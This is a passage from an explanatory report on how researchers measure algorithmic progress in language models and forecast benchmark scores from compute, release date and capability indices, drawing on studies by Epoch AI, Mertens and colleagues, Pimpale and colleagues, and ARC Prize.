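Researchers can measure algorithmic progress simply by choosing a score and tracking how much compute developers needed to reach it from year to year. The result can depend heavily on the chosen score. In image recognition, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy but every 0.7 months for 88% accuracy.

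For its 2024 study of 231 language models, Epoch AI avoided choosing a threshold by fitting one equation to all the models. It started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and assumed that parameters and training data both become more effective every year at a constant rate:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N and D are again the number of parameters and training tokens, t is the number of years since a base date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which parameters and data become more effective. The equation omits the floor on loss, which the data were too noisy to estimate precisely. The fit implies the eight-month halving time for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

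From 2014 to 2023, this adds up to a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounted for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Epoch AI also calculated Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. By this method, scaling up models and data produced 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on the two models compared. The share rose over time, from about 59% between a typical language model of 2012 and one of 2016 to 93% between a 2018 model and GPT-3.

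Epoch AI acknowledges that the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, because no recent model in the data matches an old one with that much less compute. It also acknowledges that better methods and larger training runs arrived together. Epoch AI also tried equations in which progress changes the scaling exponents, so that newer methods help large models more than small ones. These predicted held-out results about as well as the main equation. Epoch AI therefore could not determine whether a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and forecasts depend on the answer.

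Epoch AI's estimate is close to that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him as guessing about fourfold a year in 2025. Researchers who agree on how fast efficiency has risen can still disagree about whether it would have risen as fast without the growth in compute.

### The 2026 study of 809 models

The largest study so far covers a shorter period in much more detail. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores and compute estimates for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. Their regression is:

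ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The left side is the log-odds of the score y, and β₀ is a constant. C is training compute, calculated from parameter and training token counts. The period effect captures progress that all developers shared, with release dates divided into three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer effect captures lasting advantages of particular companies, the "secret sauce" of the title. The residual is whatever is specific to one model.

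A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by an estimated 0.79 (β), enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. After adjusting for compute and developer, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first. To convert this into compute, Mertens and colleagues divide 0.69 by 0.79 and raise 10 to that power, which means a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to reach the same score.

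Mertens and colleagues then compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last. The score rose from 30% to 85%, and estimated training compute rose about 5,000-fold.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
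| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The components add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. In a separate breakdown of each model's performance, Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. They put compute's share at the frontier at 80% to 90%.

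A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Compute and efficiency multiply each other, so the fair way to compare a 5,000-fold increase with a 7.5-fold one is by their logarithms:

log10(5,000) = 3.70

log10(7.5) = 0.88

3.70 / (3.70 + 0.88) = 81%

On a logarithmic scale, compute was about four times as important as shared progress. Dividing the raw factors would make it seem hundreds of times as important.

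Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores. Release period and developer together account for another 21%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Most of the models are far below the frontier, and many have similar amounts of compute but differ in their data, fine-tuning or purpose. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Even after adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles.

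Better methods have also made small models much stronger. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a 15% score fell about 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B, which scored slightly higher. For forecasting what people will be able to run cheaply, this trend matters more than the 5,000-fold growth at the top.

### How firm the 80% figure is

The 5,000-fold growth depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, since OpenAI hasn't published a figure. Mertens and colleagues took such estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai and warn that they are highly uncertain. The GPT-4.5 estimate is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If GPT-4.5 had used as much compute as Grok 4, growth since Llama 2 70B would have been about 630-fold, and the logarithmic share of compute would drop from 81% to 76%.

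GPT-4.5 is also an awkward endpoint. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that many people considered it a disappointment. In the regression, the −1.3 for peculiarities means that, relative to Llama 2 70B, GPT-4.5 fell short of what its compute predicted by the equivalent of a 44-fold difference in compute. OpenAI may have used its compute poorly, but an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would create the same apparent shortfall.

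As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Between these two models, compute contributed 1.5 to the log-odds and shared progress contributed 0.7, so compute made up about two-thirds of their sum. The split is rough because the published components don't add up to the change in score.

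Compute's estimated share also depends on the slope. For the 61 largest models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, compared with 0.79 in the full sample, while the effect of the last period was slightly larger, at 0.80. By the same conversion as before, these numbers imply a shared efficiency gain of about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Compute's share would then be 68% with the 5,000-fold growth, or 62% with the 630-fold growth. An estimate from 61 models is noisy, but these models are the most similar to frontier models. Compute remains the largest factor in all these calculations, but its share seems to range from about 60% to an upper end of 80% to 90%.

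### Good methods attract compute

Developers test a method on small models before deciding how much compute to use for it, but both language-model studies treat compute as independent of the quality of the methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) works out how this affects the estimates.

If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, a regression that does not measure the quality of methods will attribute all of the resulting improvement to compute. It will therefore overestimate the effect of compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic has better methods than xAI and can therefore release a leading model with modest resources. Larger runs would then tend to use weaker methods, so the regression would underestimate the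 effect of compute and overestimate algorithmic progress. The example is realistic, given McCandlish's account of how modest most Claude training runs were in 2026.

In simulations based on the dates and dataset sizes in Epoch AI's data, Whitfill set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression's estimate was 16.5% a year when better methods tended to be used with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to be used with smaller ones (−0.5).

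Whitfill suspects that the second kind of bias affected Epoch AI's study. In experiments that hold the methods fixed, the exponent that describes the benefit of more data is about 0.37. Epoch AI's estimate from historical data was about 0.04. Algorithmic progress is the effect of time divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Taken literally, the correction would shrink an estimated threefold yearly gain to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass, and the exponents may differ for other reasons. Epoch AI's paper suggests that the range of model sizes in its data is responsible. Still, Epoch AI's newsletter later described the criticism as potentially devastating.

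Mertens and colleagues reduce the problem by including developer effects, which control for any advantage a company kept throughout the period, but not for advantages that changed. If a company discovered a better recipe in 2024 and used it with much more compute, the regression would attribute some of the recipe's benefit to compute.

Whitfill suggests running experiments in which researchers assign compute or methods at random, or studying historical events that changed a developer's compute without affecting its methods. An unexpected chip shortage might be such an event. No study discussed here has used one.

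### Gains that appear only at scale

Even with perfect data, there may be no single number for algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally but could account for only a small part of it in small models.

They first took a small modern language model and replaced its components one at a time with older ones, such as an earlier optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training). Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test still left the total below 100-fold.

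The researchers then trained models of several sizes with two architectures: the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, the leading design before transformers appeared in 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss. Extending the curves to a typical large training run of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

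Gundlach and colleagues found another scale-dependent gain in the switch from the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data to the Chinchilla rule. They calculate that the switch saved little compute in small models but reduced the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7. Everything else they included contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these two factors by the earlier scale-dependent gain gives about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

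Much of what earlier studies measured as steady algorithmic progress may therefore have been the delayed benefit of a few inventions, which developers gained as they scaled up. Compute would then matter more than its estimated share suggests, because much of the gain credited to methods also required compute. The inventions would still be important, since developers would have got far less out of the same million-fold increase in compute without the transformer. Researchers may also have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected large budgets, in which case the gains can't be divided into separate shares for compute and methods.

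The evidence for this view has a large gap. The biggest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that their conclusions rest on an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Their results are also sensitive to the exact slope of the LSTM curve. Ho and colleagues could not test for scale dependence in their capability scores because too few of their starting models spanned several orders of magnitude of compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for a change in slope and found that the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. We would expect a rise if newer methods worked better at scale, but this one is well within the margin of error.

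Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on which old model is used for comparison. They estimate that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. If developers keep training larger mixture-of-experts models without inventing anything new, those models show no progress relative to ordinary transformers but improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs.

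Long-run figures should be treated with caution. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They add that a fuller account would include scale dependence and performance on actual tasks. The figure measures progress in matching a 2019 model, so it doesn't show how much this year's methods improve on last year's at the frontier.

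In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven text collections from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given benchmark performance 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together reduced the compute needed by only 1.57-fold a year, about half of Epoch AI's estimate.

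Patel and Han still think the work on recipes mattered, mainly because it made large training runs possible at all, since bigger models tend to become unstable or run out of memory during training. Patel and Han's own runs, about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's, were too small to measure this benefit. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. If better recipes did make large runs possible, compute growth and recipes each depended on the other, and any percentage split between them is partly arbitrary.

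### What the training-compute figures leave out

Mertens and colleagues' sample ends in March 2025, just as the main source of improvement was changing. Their compute formula covers pretraining and, where figures exist, fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning or the compute a model uses while it reasons, so they excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. When they added these models back, frontier progress depended less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor.

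Omitting compute used after pretraining became a more serious problem after the sample ended. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, all the gains in its flagship models came from training after pretraining, which used growing amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. A study that counted only pretraining compute would show no growth in compute over that period and attribute all the improvement to better methods. Counting all training compute would attribute some of the improvement to compute instead, but developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't reliably make this correction.

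The formula also leaves out compute spent on other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the usual estimates count only the small model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of that model's training compute. Something similar may explain Microsoft's 60-fold efficiency advantage in Mertens and colleagues' results, since the company trained its small Phi models largely on text that other models had generated.

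The sample may also come from an unusually compute-driven period. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as a period of mostly scaling up models and data, and suggests that new algorithms have contributed more since. Epoch AI reports in its 2026 newsletter that capabilities rose over the previous year with little growth in training compute, and considers better data the most likely reason. The share of improvement that Mertens and colleagues attributed to compute for 2022 to 2025 is therefore a poor guide to its share in 2026.

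### What an explained share means for a forecast

The share of progress that compute explains depends on how much compute varied among the models sampled, so a figure such as 80% does not measure how accurately compute predicts future models. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.8, and other influences scatter models around that line with a standard deviation of 0.9. If the models' compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, compute explains 44% of the variation. If that standard deviation is 0.3 orders of magnitude, compute explains 7%, even though its effect and the typical forecast error are the same in both samples.

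The size of the scatter is more useful to a forecaster. Mertens and colleagues' 41-fold efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles corresponds to about 1.27 in log-odds. If their regression predicts a score of 50% for a new model from a major developer, the actual score has roughly a one-in-five chance of falling outside the range from 35% to 65%. That error remains even when the forecaster knows the model's compute and developer. Forecasts of the best score among many models can be more accurate, because an unusually weak model doesn't lower the best score.

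A large share also doesn't show that compute predicts better than the date does. In the weather data, a line fitted to dates would have worked nearly as well as one fitted to computing power. Compute has an advantage only when it departs from its usual trend, or when models released at the same time differ widely in size. Forecasters need a backtest to measure that advantage.

Compute's share of past progress also isn't enough to predict the effect of a slowdown in compute. If compute supplied 80% of past progress and then stopped growing, progress would continue at a fifth of the old rate only if methods kept improving at the same speed without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that they would not, because some improvements yield their full benefit only in larger models and researchers may need large runs to discover them. But a developer with a fixed compute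 budget would have a stronger reason to search for efficient methods. The historical data contain almost no period in which frontier compute stopped growing, so they offer little evidence about which effect would be larger.

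## Backtests that compare compute, release date and capability indices

A regression can fit historical data well and still forecast badly, because the researcher fits it with all the results already known. A backtest avoids this problem by fitting each method only to earlier results and scoring it on later ones.

In backtests across all models, training compute predicts benchmark scores better than release date does, but for the best models at each point in time, the most accurate method starts from the release date.

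### How an expanding-window backtest works

A researcher could hold back models at random, but then the method might predict a 2023 model with help from models released in 2024. That is filling a gap, which is much easier than forecasting. An expanding-window backtest prevents it by holding back everything after a cutoff date and then moving the cutoff forward:

1. Sort the models by release date and divide them into, say, four groups of about equal size.
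2. Fit the method to the oldest group and predict the scores of the second.
3. Add the second group to the fitting data, refit and predict the third. Then add the third and predict the fourth.
4. Square all the misses, average the squares and take the square root, which gives the RMSE.

Each fit uses everything known up to the cutoff, as a forecaster who updated regularly would do. Every model outside the oldest group serves once as a test. But each prediction extends only as far as the next group. If the four groups cover two years, the typical forecast is for a few months ahead, and the result provides little evidence about forecasts for five years ahead.

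The cutoff has to apply to every quantity in the calculation. If a researcher computes a capability index from all the models, including those released after the cutoff, later results influence any "forecast" made with it. The choice of method can also introduce hindsight. A researcher who picks an S-curve in 2025 already knows that past scores have tended to follow one, and applying a cutoff to the data doesn't remove that knowledge.

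Some backtests hold out the models with the most compute instead of the newest ones. These test whether results from small models predict those of large models, and some of the small models may be newer than the large ones.

### Predicting benchmark scores from scaled compute

Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's benchmark results to larger models in 2020. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (May 2023) used machine-learning methods to predict results on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied language tasks, from model size and details of the test setup. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (June 2023), by David Owen, was the first systematic backtest of compute-based curves. It covers 36 models with 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute.

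Owen used scaled compute instead of raw training compute, because two models with the same raw compute can differ in how well their developers divided it between model size and data. To calculate a model's scaled compute, Owen estimated its loss from a scaling law and then found the least compute that could have reached that loss with the best division. For example, Meta used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula, a 26-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss on 2.3 trillion tokens, using 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 8B's scaled compute is therefore about half its raw compute.

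Owen fitted S-curves to the scores of models with less scaled compute and used them to predict the scores of models with more. Across a tenfold increase in compute, the predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points for whole benchmarks, such as MMLU and a hard subset of BIG-bench. That accuracy is useful in the middle of the scale. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues later estimated on a different benchmark, a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 50% to 69%, so a forecast of no change would miss by 19 points.

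Individual tasks were much harder to predict. The study's predictions still beat a simple baseline, the average score on each task, and Epoch AI reports errors below 10% for more than half the tasks. But some errors were far larger, particularly on multiple-choice tasks, where, as Schaeffer and colleagues later showed, the scoring weakens the link between performance and compute. Averaging over many tasks cancels some of these irregularities, as it did in the controlled experiments.

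Owen also found that fitting a curve reliably requires some models to have already made progress. When all the available models score near the bottom, the data hardly constrain where the steep part of the curve begins or how steep it will be.

The study forecast that BIG-bench scores would pass 80%, its figure for human-level performance, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with a roughly 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecast is conditional on compute and gives no date. The second compute figure is about eight times the first, and frontier training compute, growing fivefold a year, would take about 16 months to increase by that much.

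### Replacing compute with a measure of ability

Scaled compute adjusts for a poor split between model size and training data, but not for better text or a better training method. A developer with better text or methods gets more ability from the same scaled compute, and a single curve fitted to all developers' models does not account for this difference.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around the problem by measuring ability directly from other benchmarks. They collected the scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills, then applied principal component analysis. The first principal component, or PC-1, is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component captures as much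 of the remaining variation as possible.

The first principal component (PC-1) accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores and is close to a general average, so a model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the others. The second component gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. The three together accounted for about 97% of the variation, so a forecaster can replace a model's scores with one to three numbers and lose little information. The Epoch Capabilities Index also condenses benchmark scores, but with a different statistical model.

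Reduced to a single component, Ruan and colleagues' method consists of two equations:

ability = θ × log(training compute) + ν

log-odds of the score = β × ability + α

Each family of models has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently its developer turns compute into ability. All families share β and α, so a given ability leads to the same predicted score on a new task regardless of developer. The first equation fits well within families, where compute accounts for more than 90% of the variation in PC-1. It does not hold across families if they all use the same θ and ν, so a plain compute curve works poorly on a mixed set of models.

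In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose tasks, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that scores stay near chance in small models and rise suddenly in large ones. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that because too many of the smaller models were already close to perfect. The components predicted the larger models' scores well, and much better than training compute did. In several cases, the method predicted where the sudden rise would occur using only models that scored slightly above chance.

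Ruan and colleagues also predicted how GPT-4 would do on tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), using only results from weaker models. A compute curve could not have made this prediction because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions on the four emergent tasks remained accurate.

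All these predictions require running the model on the standard benchmarks first. They can save a researcher an expensive evaluation of an existing model. Forecasting how next year's models will perform also requires predicting their ability from either compute or release date.

### Six methods tested on 38 models

The most direct comparison of compute, date and capability measures is by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), whose *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* appeared that February. They took 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, and predicted their scores on six benchmarks:

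- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions
- BIG-Bench Hard, the difficult part of BIG-bench
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems
- GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions
- MUSR, which tests reasoning over long stories
- MMLU-Pro

Two of the six methods fit an S-curve directly from release date or scaled compute to the benchmark score. The other four first fit a straight line from date or compute to a measure of general ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the score. The measure is either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

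PC-1 stops rising once models reach the maximum scores on the benchmarks used to calculate it. Elo has no ceiling, but a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, which change over time.

The first backtest measures how well each measure predicts benchmark scores across all the models, weak and strong. The researchers ran the expanding-window procedure with four groups of models. At each cutoff, they recomputed PC-1 from the data available by then, excluding the benchmark being predicted so that a score was not used to predict itself.

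| What the forecaster knows about each later model | RMSE, all models |
|---|---|
| PC-1 from the other benchmarks | 0.068 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 0.080 |
| Scaled training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Compute predicts more accurately than release date here, with a typical error of 10 points against 15. Both measures of ability predict better than compute, which agrees with Ruan and colleagues' results on a different set of models and tasks. But these measures have an advantage because they are based on human ratings or test results for the same models.

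The second backtest covers the full forecast, from release date or compute alone to the benchmark score. The researchers counted errors only for frontier models.

| Route to the benchmark score, most accurate first | RMSE, frontier models |
|---|---|
| Release date, then PC-1 | 0.082 |
| Release date, then Elo | 0.095 |
| Scaled compute, then PC-1 | 0.105 |
| Scaled compute in one step | 0.119 |
| Release date in one step | 0.125 |
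| Scaled compute, then Elo | 0.197 |

The most accurate method uses release date to predict PC-1, then uses PC-1 to make the forecast, with a typical error of about 8 points. The best method based on compute also uses PC-1 and has a typical error of between 10 and 11 points.

Without an intermediate measure of ability, compute predicts only slightly better than release date. Its curve improved on the simplest trend, an S-curve over time, by just 0.6 of a percentage point. Release date did better than compute only when the method first predicted ability and then converted it to a score. One likely reason is that a one-step curve is fitted only to the few frontier models, whereas the two-step methods use every model in the data to fit the link between ability and score, and rely on the frontier alone only for the straight line in the first step.

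### Why compute wins across all models and date wins at the frontier

The two tables contain different kinds of variation. Developers release small and large models together, and a method based on date has to predict the same score for both. Meta released versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same day, trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took ten times the compute to train. With Mertens and colleagues' slope, that much extra compute raises a score of 50% to 69%. A compute curve can predict both scores correctly, but a date trend will be far off on at least one of them.

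Testing only models that were at the frontier when released removes most of this spread. The smaller Llama 2 drops out because better models already existed. The remaining models are mostly large for their time, and they improve because developers use more compute and because each unit of compute produces more ability. Release date is a proxy for both trends, but compute measures only the first. If efficiency triples in a year, a new model with the same compute as last year's might score 59% instead of 50%, but a compute curve fitted to the older models would still predict 50%.

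This explanation is consistent with both tables, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as part of the frontier if it scores at least as high as every model released before it, or, when they plot scores against compute, every model trained with less compute. The compute version can therefore include small, efficient recent models that the date version leaves out. As a result, the errors for the two kinds of route may come from different models, and the compute routes may be tested on more models whose efficiency an older curve would underestimate.

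None of the six methods uses release date and compute together. A method based on effective compute would, and could in principle distinguish between large and small models released on the same day while accounting for improvements in training methods over time. But it would also have to estimate the yearly efficiency gain from the same small dataset, because published estimates of that gain vary too widely to use instead.

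### How much weight the frontier result can bear

Each of the four groups has nine or ten of the 38 models, and only some of those are on the frontier. For each benchmark, the researchers skipped any group with no frontier models. They warn that the errors are noisy, and the paper's tables give no margins of error.

The lower RMSE of 0.082, compared with 0.105, could easily come from a few models. With ten predictions and an RMSE of 0.082, increasing one typical miss from 8 points to 22 raises the RMSE to 0.105. The six benchmarks are also not independent tests, because the same models appear in all of them. If a forecaster overestimates one model's general ability, all six predictions for that model will probably be too high. The advantage of compute in the first table is better supported because it is larger and based on nearly 30 tested models.

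A method that fits the data well can still predict poorly. On the full dataset, all four combinations of input and ability measure fit closely, with an R² above 0.91, including frontier Elo against the logarithm of compute. But when the later models were held back, predictions from compute through Elo missed by about 20 points (0.197), the worst result in the second table. Pimpale and colleagues don't explain the failure. Developers may have learned to make models write answers that Arena voters prefer without using more pretraining compute, so that ratings rose faster than the trend among older models would have predicted.

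The test provides only limited evidence about forecasting today's best models. Some test periods lasted only two months. The frontier was the best of 38 models on a leaderboard for open models, which in those years usually trailed the strongest closed ones. The compute figures cover only pretraining, and nearly all the models predate the period when reinforcement learning and long reasoning became major sources of improvement. Compute might predict better if researchers could count all of it, but its errors would have been larger if they had also had to forecast the later models' compute.

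Pimpale and colleagues then made forecasts for early 2026, which have since come due. They used release date both for its accuracy and because developers of most frontier models no longer publish training compute. They also chose Elo over the slightly more accurate PC-1 because nearly every frontier model had an Arena rating, but many lacked some of the benchmark scores.

They also ran into error from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts, which neither release date nor compute can capture. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. That 29-point difference is several times the typical miss in the backtest, so a forecast of an agent benchmark has to specify the scaffold as well as the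 model.

### Benchmarks where scores start near zero

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, illustrates Owen's finding that prediction works only after some progress has begun. It introduced a benchmark of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%.

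Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November, according to an ARC Prize post quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

No curve fitted in March could have given a useful forecast of this. Suppose the best score then was 0.5%. If log-odds had risen by 0.94 a year, as in the example of steady growth in compute and efficiency, the score in November would have been 0.9%. Log-odds actually rose by about 6.2 in those eight months. A forecaster could have assumed a steeper curve, but could not have used the data to choose one. When scores are near zero, tiny differences in score are large differences in log-odds. Going from 0.1% to 0.5% raises log-odds as much as going from 50% to 83%, and a model could make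 the first gain by getting through an extra level or two.

The forecast would have become much easier once a few models had scored well above zero. ARC Prize's results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. A straight line in log-odds from the end of March to Claude Opus 5 predicts between 62% and 78% for 2 September, depending on whether the March score was closer to 0.9% or 0.1%. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is just inside that range. This calculation was made in hindsight, and the scores may come from slightly different setups. The same line predicts more than 95% for mid-November, far above the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved on the standard setup. Two data points can show that scores on a benchmark have started to rise, but they are a weak basis for estimating how fast.

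Part of the jump comes from the scoring rule. *ARC-AGI-3* squares its efficiency score, so a system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Slow but real progress therefore barely changes the score. As with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability, a finer measure, such as the number of levels completed or actions taken, would have given forecasters more information.

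The test setup accounts for another part. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An alternative, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 to these two changes. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. Its release date and training compute were the same for all these scores.

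The setup can't explain everything, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter. ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do. It had expected AI systems to keep needing far more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. Instead, models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. If understanding a game is close to all-or-nothing, scores will rise abruptly even if the underlying ability improves smoothly.

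ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the series made up of puzzles from 2019, is a harder case for compute as a predictor. Scores barely rose during five years of growth in pretraining. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that they rose sharply only when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering, and that models without that ability still did poorly in March 2026. A curve based on pretraining compute would have stayed almost flat and missed the change. Specialised systems further weaken the link between compute and scores. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's 2026 competition scored 72.56% and that anyone can run it offline.

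Scores on related tests would not have been a reliable guide either. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-5.6 scores 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released three months later, scores slightly lower on the older test, at 91.3%, but 97.46% on the newer one. Some of this gap may come from the setup, though even three times GPT-5.6's score would be only 23%. Ruan and colleagues' method depends on a stable relationship between the old tests and the new one, which a forecaster can estimate only after some models have begun to succeed at the new test.

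## Trend lines over time: capability indices and task length

In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, the most accurate method for frontier models used a straight line fitted to a general measure of ability against release date. Epoch AI publishes this kind of line for the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR does so for time horizons. Both extend their lines as new models come out.

### How Epoch AI puts different benchmarks on one scale

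A single benchmark can compare only models of roughly similar strength. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. Ho and colleagues link benchmarks through the models tested on more than one. If several models do well on an old benchmark and poorly on a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. The new benchmark can then rank models that are too strong for the old one.

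Their S-curve sets the log-odds of a score equal to the benchmark's slope times the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula would give scores of 23% for GPT-4 (capability 1.60), 33% for GPT-4o (1.77), 82% for o3 (2.51), and 88% for GPT-5 (2.65).

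Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes from benchmark scores. They start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjust them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Many sets of numbers would fit equally well because, for example, adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. They therefore fix WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, and measure everything else relative to it. They also drop models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models would be poorly connected to the rest.

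The formula fits best on benchmarks with many results, explaining 81% of the variation on average where there are more than 40 scores. Its errors arise partly because models specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Forecasters who use the index to predict a score on one test have to allow for such differences between developers.

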